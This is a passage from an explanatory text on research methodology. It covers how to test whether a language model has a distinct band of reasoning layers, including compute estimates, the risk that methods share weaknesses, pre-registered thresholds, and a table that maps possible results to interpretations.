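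One-token answers reduce the compute needed to repeat the experiment. Testing the intact model, the band, 16 control bands, four border shifts and 100 scattered sets on 6,000 questions would take 732,000 forward passes, plus those for the search and transplants. A single-layer removal study on a 28-layer model, with 1,000 written solutions of 200 tokens, would take 5.6 million. Training new models from different random starting weights would take far more compute. The training would probably have to use small models, although Ng thinks a separate reasoning region develops only in large ones.

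### Methods that share a weakness

Agreement between methods is convincing only if the methods could have failed separately. Suppose a result is five times as likely if the model has a reasoning band as if it has only a general-purpose stage. Two independent results of this kind would favour the band by 25 to 1, but two analyses of the same activations that always agree would favour it by only 5 to 1.

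Layer clustering, intrinsic dimension and head-interaction scores all use recorded activations, so a peculiarity of the prompts could affect all of them. Repeating and removing layers both depend on how well later layers handle unfamiliar input. If these two methods give the same borders, the borders may be where the residual stream changes abruptly.

Experiments that intervene on a model can still mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) considers three common kinds of evidence that a model uses a piece of information: a few components account for most of the effect, transplanting activations changes the output, and a classifier can read the information. All three can partly reflect unrelated factors. The paper proposes removing only the information under test and keeping everything else as similar as possible. To study reasoning this way, an experiment would transplant activations between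 problems that have the same wording and answer labels and differ only in the inference.

The strongest experiment would combine removal, transplants and a separately trained model, each tested on different problems. A clustering result could help choose the band beforehand, but that result should not also count as confirmation.

### Deciding what the results would mean

Researchers should write down what each result would mean before they run the experiment. Mahale set numerical thresholds and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. The plan should also state its assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that made causal claims about model internals and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind those claims. They recommend testing at least one assumption and explaining how the conclusion would change if it failed. Here the most doubtful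 assumption is that replacing a band's output with its average removes only the information the band supplied. Repeating the removal with the band's outputs from other problems, instead of the average, would test this.

The table's 20-point threshold for selectivity is only an example, but the researchers would have to choose a threshold before seeing the results.

| Result on new problems | What it would support |
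|---|---|
| The band scores above 20 on all three kinds of reasoning, the score drops at both borders, scattered sets score lower, and answers follow the transplants | One reasoning band |
| Removing the band hurts reasoning and equally hard control tasks by similar amounts | A general-purpose middle stage |
| Two or more separated bands each score above 20, and the layers between them do not | Several bands |
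| The score is above 20 but changes smoothly as the borders move | Gradual change with depth |
| No band stands out, and reasoning declines steadily as more layers go, wherever they are | Reasoning spread over all layers |
| Removing selected neurons causes most of the selective loss, and removing other neurons from the same layers does not | Scattered neurons |
| Accuracy and log-odds disagree, different kinds of ablation disagree, the margin of error includes both 0 and 20, or separately trained models differ | Undecided |

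Some results would support a narrower claim. If the band passed every test for logic but scored near 0 on arithmetic and chained facts, it could be an area for logic but not for reasoning in general. If it passed every test except the border test, it could be a specialised region, but researchers could not say exactly which layers belonged to it. If no band stood out, the researchers should repeat the experiment with wider bands, because neighbouring layers might be compensating for one another.
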